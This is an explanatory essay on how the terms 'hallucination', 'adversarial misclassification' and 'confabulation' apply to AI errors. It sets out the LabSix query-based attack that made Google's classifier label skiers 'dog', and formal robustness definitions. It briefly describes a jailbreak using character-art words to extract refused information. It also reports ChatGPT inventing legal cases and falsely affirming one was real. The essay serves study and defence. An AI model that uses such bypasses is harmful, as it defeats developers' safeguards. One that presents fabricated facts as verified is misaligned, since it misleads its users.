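# Terminology for AI failure modes: hallucination, adversarial misclassification and confabulation

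## Two kinds of machine error and how one word came to cover both

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" usually means false or unsupported content, such as an invented quotation or a nonexistent book, that a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) presents as sound. Journalists and some researchers have also used the word for the error an image classifier makes when someone alters a picture to fool it. Specialists tend to call that error adversarial misclassification, and some writers on language models prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for definitions of "hallucination", found 333 records that offered one, and concluded that no consistent definition exists.

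Two incidents, one from December 2017 and one from spring 2023, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of error. Most of the arguments about terminology can be tested against them.

### A photograph of skiers with the label "dog"

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of labels. Engineers train it on a large set of correctly labeled examples, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. For a new image, the model computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service for programmers, works this way with several thousand labels, but it returns a short list for each image instead of only the top label.

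In December 2017 a group of MIT students announced an attack on that service in LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI*. One of their test photographs showed "a pair of human skiers", as IEEE Spectrum described it. Google's classifier had correctly given the original photograph labels that included "skiing" and "ski", and none for a dog. After the students altered the photograph, it still looked like skiers to a person, but the classifier ranked "Dog" first with a score of 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" second with 87% (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, 2018).

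The 91% for "dog" is a "confidence score" from Google's service, and the students judged these scores to be neither probabilities nor any other standard quantity. The nine scores in the published result add up to 634%, so they cannot be the chances of nine rival answers. The other labels included "Snow" at 84%, "Arctic" at 70%, "Winter" at 67% and "Ice" at 65%, all of them reasonable, so the classifier still described the scenery correctly when it misidentified the people in it.

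The alteration is a perturbation, a change to an input that is usually small by some stated measure of distance. LabSix measured it by the largest change to any single colour value. If the original picture is a list *x* of numbers between 0 and 1, and the altered picture is a list *x′*, the students required that |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ 0.1 for every position *i*. No value could change by more than a tenth of its range, but all of them could change at once.

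Finding a perturbation that works is harder when the attacker cannot look inside the model. The students could not use the obvious method of starting with the photograph of the skiers and raising its score for "dog", because Google's service gave that photograph no "dog" score. They started instead with a photograph of a real dog, moved its pixels part of the way toward the skiers, and checked that the service still listed "dog". They then alternated between finding changes that raised the dog score and moving the picture closer to the skiers, until it was within the permitted distance.

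To learn which changes would raise the score, they sent the classifier many copies of the current picture, each with different random noise. They then averaged the noise patterns, giving more weight to those that had scored well. The average roughly gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. In laboratory runs against InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier, with a bound half as large, this method made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

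An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered or chosen so that a model gives a wrong output, and adversarial misclassification is the wrong label that results. Calling the label wrong requires a ground truth, the answer that evaluators accept as correct and compare with the model's output. For the skiers, ground truth is what people report when they look at the picture. The students chose "dog" arbitrarily, and another target label would have demonstrated the same thing.

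### Court decisions that no court issued

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again. Training consists largely of adjusting the model to give high probability to the text that actually came next in a very large body of human writing. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes the models as predicting the next word from patterns and guessing when they lack the answer. The procedure does not include looking anything up in a record of what is true unless engineers connect the model to a search tool or a database.

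Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, had heard of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, from press reports and his family, and he took it for a "super search engine". His firm's client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims against international carriers. Schwartz wanted legal authority to support the argument that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

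In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel later reconstructed the exchange from the chat history. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue his side of the point. It produced a general discussion that reached the conclusion he wanted but cited no cases. He then typed a series of requests, including "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and in the judge's words "the chatbot complied by making them up." Six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist.

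Castel went through several of them in detail, giving the most space to *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It names three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. Its docket number and citation are in the proper form but belong to other cases. It begins as a wrongful death claim and turns into the complaint of a passenger who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Some of the decisions it quotes in support do not exist. Others are real, with correct names and citations, but do not contain the quoted words or have nothing to do with the point. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that the standard legal databases carried it.

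In June 2023 Castel ordered Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay $5,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel punished them for failing to check the cases and then standing by them after neither Avianca nor the court could find them. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool.

Establishing the ground truth in *Mata* required a search of court records, which the skiers example did not. LoDuca, who signed the filing, had read it for style and noticed nothing wrong. Avianca's lawyers and the court each searched for the cases, and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

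The outputs also differ. Google's classifier attached "dog", a label already on its list, to the wrong picture, whereas the language model made up the *Varghese* case, including its parties, judges and reasoning. Nobody had tampered with the language model's input. Schwartz's prompts were leading, since they asked for support for a conclusion he had already chosen, but ordinary users make such requests. He did not want a false answer, whereas LabSix had designed an algorithm to obtain one.

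### The clinical meanings

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception with no cause outside the body. Maleki and colleagues quote the psychiatrist Jan Dirk Blom, who defines it as a percept that a waking person has "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus". In an illusion, the stimulus is real but the person misperceives it, as when someone mistakes a coat on a door for an intruder. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite plain evidence against it. Confabulation is the production of a false account without intent to deceive, typically by a patient with damaged memory who fills a gap and mistakes the result for a recollection.

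None of these clinical terms fits software exactly, and a sizeable literature objects to borrowing them at all. Used as loose analogies, though, they put the two incidents in different categories. Google's classifier had a stimulus, the altered photograph, and misidentified it, which is closer to an illusion. ChatGPT's precedents involved no perception, and the closest clinical term is confabulation. "Hallucination" in its strict clinical sense fits neither incident well, but the word came to be used for both, partly because it entered computing with yet another meaning.

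### Hallucination as a technique

An early technical use of "hallucination" appears in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986). Mjolsness wanted a neural network that would take a noisy fingerprint, with its sweat pores and smudged ridges, and return a clean one. He planned to start with a network that turned random input into plausible, clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a stage he called "hallucination", and then modify it so that a real print produced a clean print close to it. He saw hallucination as a sign of progress because he reasoned that a network needs the right "vocabulary" of outputs before anyone can refine which output goes with which input. He did not arrive at a satisfactory network for full two-dimensional prints. Of the technical uses of the word, his is the closest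 to the clinical definition, because the output contains a pattern that nothing in the input accounts for.

Invention was also the goal of work on sharpening small, blurred faces from surveillance cameras. Baker and Kanade (1999) described the method in a technical report, *Hallucinating Faces*, in September 1999. Their conference paper of the same title, Baker and Kanade (2000), followed in March 2000, so histories of the term give either year.

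Their program learns from a collection of sharp portraits. For each pixel of the output, it finds the blurred training face that best matches the blurred input at that spot, and copies the fine edges from the sharp version of that face. It then computes the picture that best fits both the input and the copied edges. From a few frames of 12 by 16 pixels, it could produce a recognisable face of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels as a single frame. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," the two wrote, and they pointed with some satisfaction to eyebrows and lips that appeared although the input held "little evidence for them".

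Baker and Kanade made their blurred inputs by shrinking sharp photographs, so they could check the invented detail against the originals. On faces, their program came much closer to the originals than ordinary interpolation did. On a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than interpolation. Filling in what is usually there gave good results on inputs that resembled the program's training examples and bad results on others. This is useful to remember when "hallucination" later becomes the name of a defect, because the same procedure produced both kinds of result.

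Later writers have sometimes overlooked this origin. Maleki and colleagues describe an early period when computer vision treated hallucination as useful for raising resolution or filling in missing parts of an image, and a later shift toward using the term for errors. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026), however, cites them for the view that the term started with image generators whose output contained distorted or fabricated objects.

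### The turn toward error

That turn happened in several places, without much coordination. In the 2000s, researchers in statistical machine translation were already describing hallucinations as a way their systems failed. In 2015 Saurabh Gupta and Jitendra Malik used the word in computer vision, for mistakes by programs that had to work out who was doing what to whom in a photograph. The same year the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published a blog post about small language models he had trained to write one character at a time. One of them, imitating Wikipedia, had produced a citation with a web link that led nowhere, and Karpathy remarked that the model had hallucinated it. He was applying the modern term to an invented citation eight years before *Mata*, but he offered the example as a curiosity, and nobody had relied on the link.

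By 2017 translation systems had moved to neural networks, and the complaint had become sharper. Maleki and colleagues quote a description from that year of output that is "often quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". Sources disagree about who first called this behaviour "hallucination"; some name researchers at Google. Others soon found that they could deliberately provoke such output by perturbing the source sentence, which made these translation errors similar to adversarial examples.

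Journalists were also using the word. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* explained adversarial examples to general readers with the case of a driverless car. An attacker need not take control of the car, the article said, because the method "shows it a kind of a hallucination". The article is undated, but it discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot launched and withdrawn in March 2016, so it dates from that month or later. The word fits another of the article's examples better, because the input, like Mjolsness's random input, depicted nothing. Ian Goodfellow, then at Google and a leading researcher on these attacks, had fed a classifier random white noise, and the label it returned most often was "horse".

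In December 2017, Wired applied the word "hallucinations" to LabSix's own work in a report on the attack against Google Cloud Vision. Slashdot's *Researchers Fooled a Google AI Into Thinking a Rifle Was a Helicopter* (2017) reproduced the passage. The rifle photograph comes from the same project as the skiers, and the first version of *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) used both. Wired introduced adversarial examples as "specially designed optical illusions" and two sentences later advised readers to "think of them as hallucinations for algorithms." This wording blurs the clinical distinction between misreading a stimulus and perceiving one that is absent.

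These articles also differ on what the hallucination is. For Popular Science and for Wired in 2017, it is the doctored picture that the attacker shows to the machine. In a longer Wired piece by Tom Simonite, published in March 2018 under the headline "AI has a hallucination problem that's proving tough to fix", the word refers to the machine's response. Simonite wrote that small changes to images, text or audio can fool such systems "into perceiving things that aren't there". This use is much closer to the clinical meaning, and it describes the dog label fairly well, if one accepts that a classifier perceives.

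### Objections from a linguist and from Wired

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, answered Simonite within a day or so in Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018). He observed that Simonite's article was entirely about attacks, in which someone adjusts an input step by step until the result is impressively wrong. Readers of his blog knew that Google's translation service went wrong without any such effort. Given random strings of vowels, the Vietnamese alphabet, one repeated Japanese character or random typing on a Thai keyboard, it produced fluent sentences with no basis in the input. Liberman considered the quirk itself fairly harmless and easy to guard against, but he was concerned about the underlying weakness: the software did not recognise nonsense, and turned inputs far outside its training data into half-sensible replies.

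An engineer who worked on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, objected in the comments that no one could train a system to recognise every piece of garbage. Liberman replied that people have had no such training either, and they cope by asking, "Excuse me, what did you say?"

Liberman distinguished two routes to a wrong output, an optimised attack and a simple odd input. He called the translations "spectacular hallucinations" and did not object to Simonite's use of the word for attacks. One of his commenters then showed that even ordinary input could produce such errors. The translator had turned a Hungarian phrase for 60 decagrams of beef shin into "60 dkg beetle bark". *Mata*, where a normal request got a fluent, false reply, belongs at this end of the range. The skiers belong at the other end, and Goodfellow's white noise falls somewhere in the middle, which suggests that the two kinds of error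 do not divide neatly into pictures and text.

Wired also published the opposite view in 2019. Reporting on MIT research into what classifiers respond to when they are fooled, Louise Matsakis wrote of algorithms that fall for adversarial examples that "they're not hallucinating—they're seeing something that people don't", a line that MIT News picked up. If she is right, Simonite's description is wrong to claim that nothing is there; the altered photograph of the skiers did, after all, begin as a photograph of a dog.

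### Chatbots take over the word

Chatbots soon led the public to associate "hallucination" with false statements. In July 2021 Facebook, now Meta, released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 with a warning that it was prone to hallucinations, which the company explained as "confident statements that are not true". In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, with a similar warning, and withdrew it two days later amid complaints about its accuracy and offensive output. ChatGPT followed on November 30. News organisations, including The New York Times, began using "hallucination" for its errors, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense to its entry for the word.

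The research literature changed too. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science before ChatGPT, but found them across medicine, law and other fields afterward. They excluded face hallucination and other unrelated senses, so the disagreement among their 333 records is between writers who all have language models in mind, and the word's older use in computer vision cannot explain it.

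Ordinary usage has not converged since then either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be hallucinating less but still give inaccurate answers in polished, confident language. The article treats obvious hallucinations as easy to catch and plausible falsehoods as the real danger. Those falsehoods would also be hallucinations under Meta's 2021 definition. It is not obvious which of the Axios categories *Varghese* belongs in. Castel thought its legal analysis was "gibberish", yet it looked like a judicial decision and got past two lawyers.

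There is also pressure to widen the term again. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* argues that discussion of hallucination should extend beyond language models to image synthesis, decision-making systems and future technologies, since similar phenomena may occur in all of them. If so, the dog among the skiers could again be called a hallucination, a term Wired applied to it in 2017 and dropped in 2019. The question to settle is whether it should be, and whether a label that an attacker forced on a classifier and a precedent that a chatbot made up on request are one kind of failure or two kinds that share a name.

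## How the robustness literature defines an adversarial error

Calling a model's answer an error requires comparing it with another answer, and researchers on adversarial examples have used different answers for this comparison. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions then in use into three groups. All three lead to the same conclusion about the photograph of the skiers, but in other cases they lead to very different conclusions, even about whether a perfect model is fragile.

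### Three comparisons

A model *h* gives an input *x* the label *h*(*x*), and the true labeling *c* gives it the label *c*(*x*). An attacker changes *x* to a nearby input *x′*. Every definition compares the model's label for the altered input, *h*(*x′*), with another label, but the definitions differ in which label they use.

| Definition | The attack succeeds when | The model's label for the altered input differs from |
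|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | *h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*) | the model's label for the original |
| Corrupted instance | *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x*) | the true label of the original |
| Error region | *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x′*) | the true label of the altered input |

The prediction-change definition doesn't use ground truth, so a researcher can test for it by running the model on the original input and the altered one. The corrupted-instance definition treats the altered input as a damaged copy of the original, for which the model should still give the original's label. The error region is the set of all inputs that the model labels wrongly, and under the error-region definition an attacker succeeds by changing *x* into an input *x′* in that set. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this last definition because only it guarantees that the model has misclassified *x′*. This comparison takes the true labels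 as given, and whether "dog" is a mistake, given what the attacker put into the pixels, is a separate dispute.

The definitions agree about the skiers because two conditions hold. First, Google's classifier labeled the original photograph correctly, *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. Second, people still saw skiers in the altered photograph, so the true label did not change, *c*(*x′*) = *c*(*x*), and corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". They accept that both conditions are reasonable for many image tasks, but neither holds in general.

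Researchers summarise a model's resistance to attack with two quantities. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which an attack can succeed within a fixed budget *r*, the farthest the attacker may move. In its error-region form, with *d* for distance, it is

Risk_r(*h*, *c*) = Pr over *x* [ some *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *r* has *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x′*) ].

With a budget of zero this is the ordinary error rate. Adversarial robustness has no budget. It is the average distance from an input to the nearest successful attack:

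Rob(*h*, *c*) = E over *x* [ smallest *d*(*x*, *x′*) for which *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x′*) ].

Changing the last comparison in either formula gives the versions for prediction change and corrupted instance. Both formulas depend only on whether a suitable *x′* exists. An attacker may still lack the time or information to find one, as LabSix's tens of thousands of queries per image suggest.

### An example with twenty bits

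Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs are strings of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The true rule is an AND rule, which labels a string 1 if every bit on a certain list is 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has also learned an AND rule, but its list may be different.

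Suppose the true list has 4 bits, and the model's list has those 4 and 16 more. The model is then wrong only when the 4 shared bits are all 1 and at least one of the 16 extra bits is 0. This has probability 1/16 × (1 − 2⁻¹⁶), or about 6.25%, so the model is right on almost 94% of strings. How many bits must an attacker flip, on average?

**Prediction change.** If any of the model's 20 bits is 0, the model outputs 0, and the attacker can change that output only by turning every one of those zeros into a 1. A random string has an average of 10 zeros among the 20 bits. With probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, it has none, so the model outputs 1 and a single flip changes the output. The average number of flips needed is therefore 10 + 2⁻²⁰, which matches the general formula that Diochnos and colleagues prove, |*h*|/2 + 2^(−|*h*|), where |*h*| is the number of bits in the model's list.

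**Corrupted instance.** The attacker now wants the model's label to differ from the true label of the original string. In 1/16 of strings the core bits are all 1, so the true label is 1. The model nearly always outputs 0 for these strings, so the attacker needs no flips. In the other 15/16 the true label is 0, and the attacker must again turn every zero on the list of 20 into a 1. Zeros among the core bits add 2 flips to the overall average. Zeros among the extra bits average 8 per string, but the attacker flips them only in 15/16 of cases, so they add 7.5. The total is 9.5, plus the same 2⁻²⁰ for the string of all ones.

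**Error region.** The attacker needs a string that the model labels wrongly, which means one with all core bits at 1 and at least one extra bit at 0. Setting the core bits to 1 takes 2 flips on average. With probability 2⁻¹⁶ the extra bits are all 1 and the attacker needs one more flip, so the average total is 2 + 2⁻¹⁶ flips.

The gap between 10 and 2 can be seen in a string with nine zeros, one in a core bit and eight in the extra bits. Flipping the core bit changes the true label to 1 while the model still outputs 0, so one flip causes a real error. This error does not count under prediction change or corrupted instance because the model's output has not changed. To succeed under those definitions, the attacker must flip all nine zeros. The model then outputs 1, which counts as a successful attack even though the true label is now also 1.

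A perfect model's list is exactly the 4 true bits. No string is in its error region, so under the error-region definition its robustness is infinite and its risk is zero at any budget. Under the prediction-change definition, its robustness is 4/2 + 2⁻⁴ = 2.0625 flips. The corrupted-instance figure is the same because the model always classifies the original string correctly.

| Model's list | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
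|---|---|---|---|
| 4 true bits and 16 others | about 10 | about 9.5 | about 2 |
| exactly the 4 true bits | 2.0625 | 2.0625 | infinite |

Anyone who chose between these models by prediction change or corrupted instance would choose the faulty one.

Ordinary learning algorithms can produce overlong lists like this. Diochnos and colleagues ran a textbook algorithm, FIND-S, which starts with every bit on its list and deletes any bit that is 0 in a training example whose true label is 1. They trained it on 7,232 random strings of 100 bits. When the true list had 20 bits or more, the training set almost never contained an example with the label 1, so the algorithm kept all 100 bits. The resulting model was hardly ever wrong on random strings. Its robustness was about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but under the error-region definition it was about half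 the length of the true list, or 10 flips for a list of 20. The three figures were much closer for another algorithm, which keeps its lists short, so how much the choice of definition matters depends on the model.

Under the error-region definition, an attacker facing any model with a 1% error rate on uniformly random 10,000-bit strings can reach an error by flipping, on average, at most about 117 bits, whatever the true rule is. Diochnos and colleagues caution that such results do not cover the kinds of distribution that produce images or voices.

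### Requiring the true label to stay the same

One way to settle the disagreement is to write both conditions into the definition. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, did so, using a reference classifier as the standard of truth; for images, the reference is human vision. In the notation above, a perturbation within the size limit is adversarial only if

- *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*): the model is right about the original;
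- *c*(*x′*) = *c*(*x*): the true label has not changed;
- *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x*): the model is wrong about the altered input.

Suggala and colleagues require the model to classify *x* correctly before the attack, because a model that already misclassifies *x* has made a standard error that no attacker caused. They also require the true label to stay the same, because nearby inputs can belong to different classes. If two such inputs lie very close together, a model can classify both correctly only by changing its label over a short distance, which the usual definitions treat as a lack of robustness. Suggala and colleagues argue that this had misled researchers into believing that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They prove that under their own definition, when the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, a model that minimises ordinary and adversarial risk together is also as accurate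 as possible. They still consider adversarial training useful because ordinary training does not always find such a model.

The twenty-bit example shows a drawback of the stricter definition. Under that definition, the model is open to attack only on strings whose 20 bits are all 1, about one in a million, where flipping an extra bit makes it output 0 although the true label is still 1. On every other string that it labels correctly, the true label is 0, and any change that makes the model output 1 also makes the true label 1. The model therefore counts as almost perfectly secure, although about two flips turn a typical string into one it mislabels.

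The later definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires the true label to stay the same, so the true labeling can have no adversarial perturbations. It does not require the model to be right at the start, so if the model is wrong about *x*, even a perturbation of zero (no change) counts as adversarial. Suggala and colleagues exclude that case. The difference matters for any comparison with hallucination, where usually nobody has altered the input.

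### Changes that leave the model's answer the same

The one-flip error in the twenty-bit example has a counterpart in image recognition. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that neural networks are too sensitive to changes irrelevant to their task and too invariant to relevant ones. They showed that one could change the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard datasets without changing the network's internal activations.

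*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives matching definitions of the two failures. A sensitivity adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model labels differently from the original, on the assumption that the true label is still the same. An invariance adversarial example is a slightly changed input whose true label is different but which the model labels the same as the original. If *h* is the model's label and *c* is the true label, then *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*) but *c*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x*). The paper also requires *x′* to have a recognisable label, so an attacker cannot succeed by making the picture unrecognisable. In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models that are too invariant still output 3.

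Such a case is an attack only under the error-region comparison. The other two exclude it because the model's prediction has not changed and still matches the original input's true label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in the usual sense, since no perturbation can change its answer, but useless. They then show how one defect can make a model that is nearly always right change its answer when it shouldn't and keep its answer when it should change. In their artificial task, the model has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Their model measures the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker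 can move a point along the outer sphere so that the omitted coordinates account for more of its distance from the centre. The measured distance then shrinks, and the model wrongly places the point on the inner sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the omitted coordinates. The measured distance stays the same, so the model still places the point on the inner sphere.

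Tramèr and colleagues tested for invariance on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For each image, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original toward it within a size limit. They also edited 50 images by hand under the same limit. Forty people labeled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program's alterations changed the label people gave in 37% of cases, and the hand edits did so in 88%.

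They then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model's output matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people now gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original digit's label, and many of the altered digits had become different digits.

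Defended models generally did worse on this test than an undefended one. When the program's alterations at the 0.4 limit changed the labels people gave, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the altered images and one of the robust models on 8%. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had built models robust to such large changes. Their result is therefore a reason to be wary of high size limits, but it does not show that photograph classifiers defended against much smaller changes have the same fault.

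Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see. In one demonstration by Tramèr and colleagues, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the image by the same total pixel distance as random noise that nobody would notice. An ideal measure, if one existed, would solve the problem by placing every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program that had it could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labeled example.

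### Why practice uses the corrupted-instance form

Measuring error-region risk requires the true label of every altered input. Test collections supply labels only for the original inputs, while an attack algorithm generates thousands of new, unlabeled images. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) give this as the reason the error-region form usually cannot be measured, and they adopt the corrupted-instance form instead. Tramèr and colleagues could apply the error-region test only by asking people to label a few hundred images.

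The standard measure is robust error, the probability that some permitted change Δ makes the model miss the original label *y*:

L_ε(*h*) = Pr over (*x*, *y*) [ some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε has *h*(*x* + Δ) ≠ *y* ].

Robust accuracy is one minus this figure. An image counts towards it only if the model labels the image correctly before any change and after every permitted change. Testers cannot try every change, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that limit.

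A robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the usual distinctions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack aims for any wrong label. LabSix's attack on Google was black-box and targeted. According to the NIST report, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

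In benchmarks, the threat model is mostly a limit on how much an image may change. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, scores most of its models on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes such as cats and airplanes. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. Other versions of the test limit the total change to the image, use CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, or use ImageNet's larger photographs with a limit of 4/255. LabSix's limit of a tenth of the range is about 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that a change of that size can make people mislabel CIFAR-10 pictures, so a limit that left the skiers recognisable would be too loose for these smaller images.

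RobustBench tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table, at the 8/255 limit, included these results:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

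The best entry is a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. An attacker within the limit can still get a wrong label for about 26 of every 100 test images, including the 6 that the model gets wrong without any attack. RobustBench listed 42.66% as the best figure on CIFAR-100. The newest models in the CIFAR-10 table date from 2024, so the published record there had stood for almost two years.

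Some scores have fallen after publication. A model called MeanSparse reached 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but attacks adapted to its defence lowered its score to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and one from 18.50% to 7.40%. For this reason, RobustBench invites outsiders to submit better attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field and cite one study that broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

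Defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models from the leaderboard with undefended ones. On average, the defended models were 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model on the same data, depending on the test, and 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent. The proof by Suggala and colleagues suggests that this claim is too strong if the true label has to stay fixed, but it doesn't provide a method for building the ideal classifier.

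Wang and colleagues object to using the worst-case standard when no attacker is involved. A hospital whose scanners add random noise needs to know how often the noise will cause a wrong diagnosis, which adversarial risk does not measure. A model could withstand every permitted change on 80% of scans and still fail often on the rest. They would prefer a model that is right under 95% of random changes overall, even if an attacker could defeat it on more scans. Their measure still compares predictions with the original label, but averages over likely changes instead of using the worst permitted one.

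### Definitions without a size limit

Researchers first adopted the size limit for convenience. In 2017 Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot described an adversarial example as an input "intentionally designed by an attacker to fool the model" into an incorrect output. Tramèr and colleagues call this the broadest accepted definition and write it as any input *x′* created so that *h*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x′*). This is the error-region comparison with no limit on distance. The definition was hard to use because someone has to supply the true label of *x′*, so researchers turned to small changes, which they could assume did not change the label.

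Without a limit on the size of the change, a definition needs another way to separate an attack from an ordinary mistake. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an attacker who starts with an 8 and may change it as much as he likes. He could replace it with an unaltered image of another digit that the model misreads as an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper does not insist on a size limit but requires that an adversary's algorithm created the input. The broad definition uses the attacker's intention to make the distinction. Under either definition, the same picture with the same wrong label may or may not be an adversarial example, depending on where it came from.

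Attackers outside the laboratory have little reason to keep their changes small. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. They also report that researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. A size limit of 8/255 would exclude most such methods.

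The NIST report defines adversarial examples in three ways. In its account of attacks on deployed models, they are similar to the original sample but "alter the model predictions to the attacker's choices". Its section on evasion describes samples whose classification an attacker can change to any class they choose, "often with only minimal perturbation", so a small change is typical but not required. The glossary doesn't mention similarity and defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model.

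The phrase about the attacker's choices introduces a comparison that Diochnos and colleagues did not list, between the model's output *h*(*x′*) and the label *t* that the attacker wants. The attack succeeds when *h*(*x′*) = *t*, whatever the true label is. This criterion fits LabSix, whose members picked "dog" in advance. It fits untargeted attacks less well, although the same report covers them, because the attacker does not choose which wrong label results.

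The glossary's word "misbehavior" extends the term "adversarial example" beyond wrong labels, so it also covers chatbot responses. Vassilev and colleagues include an attack in which a user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters, and a chatbot that would have refused the plain word then gives the harmful information. This is a failure even if the information is accurate, because the developer meant the chatbot to withhold it.

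All three NIST wordings still require that someone modified an input, so they exclude a model's error on an unaltered photograph. They also exclude *Mata*, because nobody had tampered with Schwartz's requests.

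## Whether a fooled classifier has made a mistake

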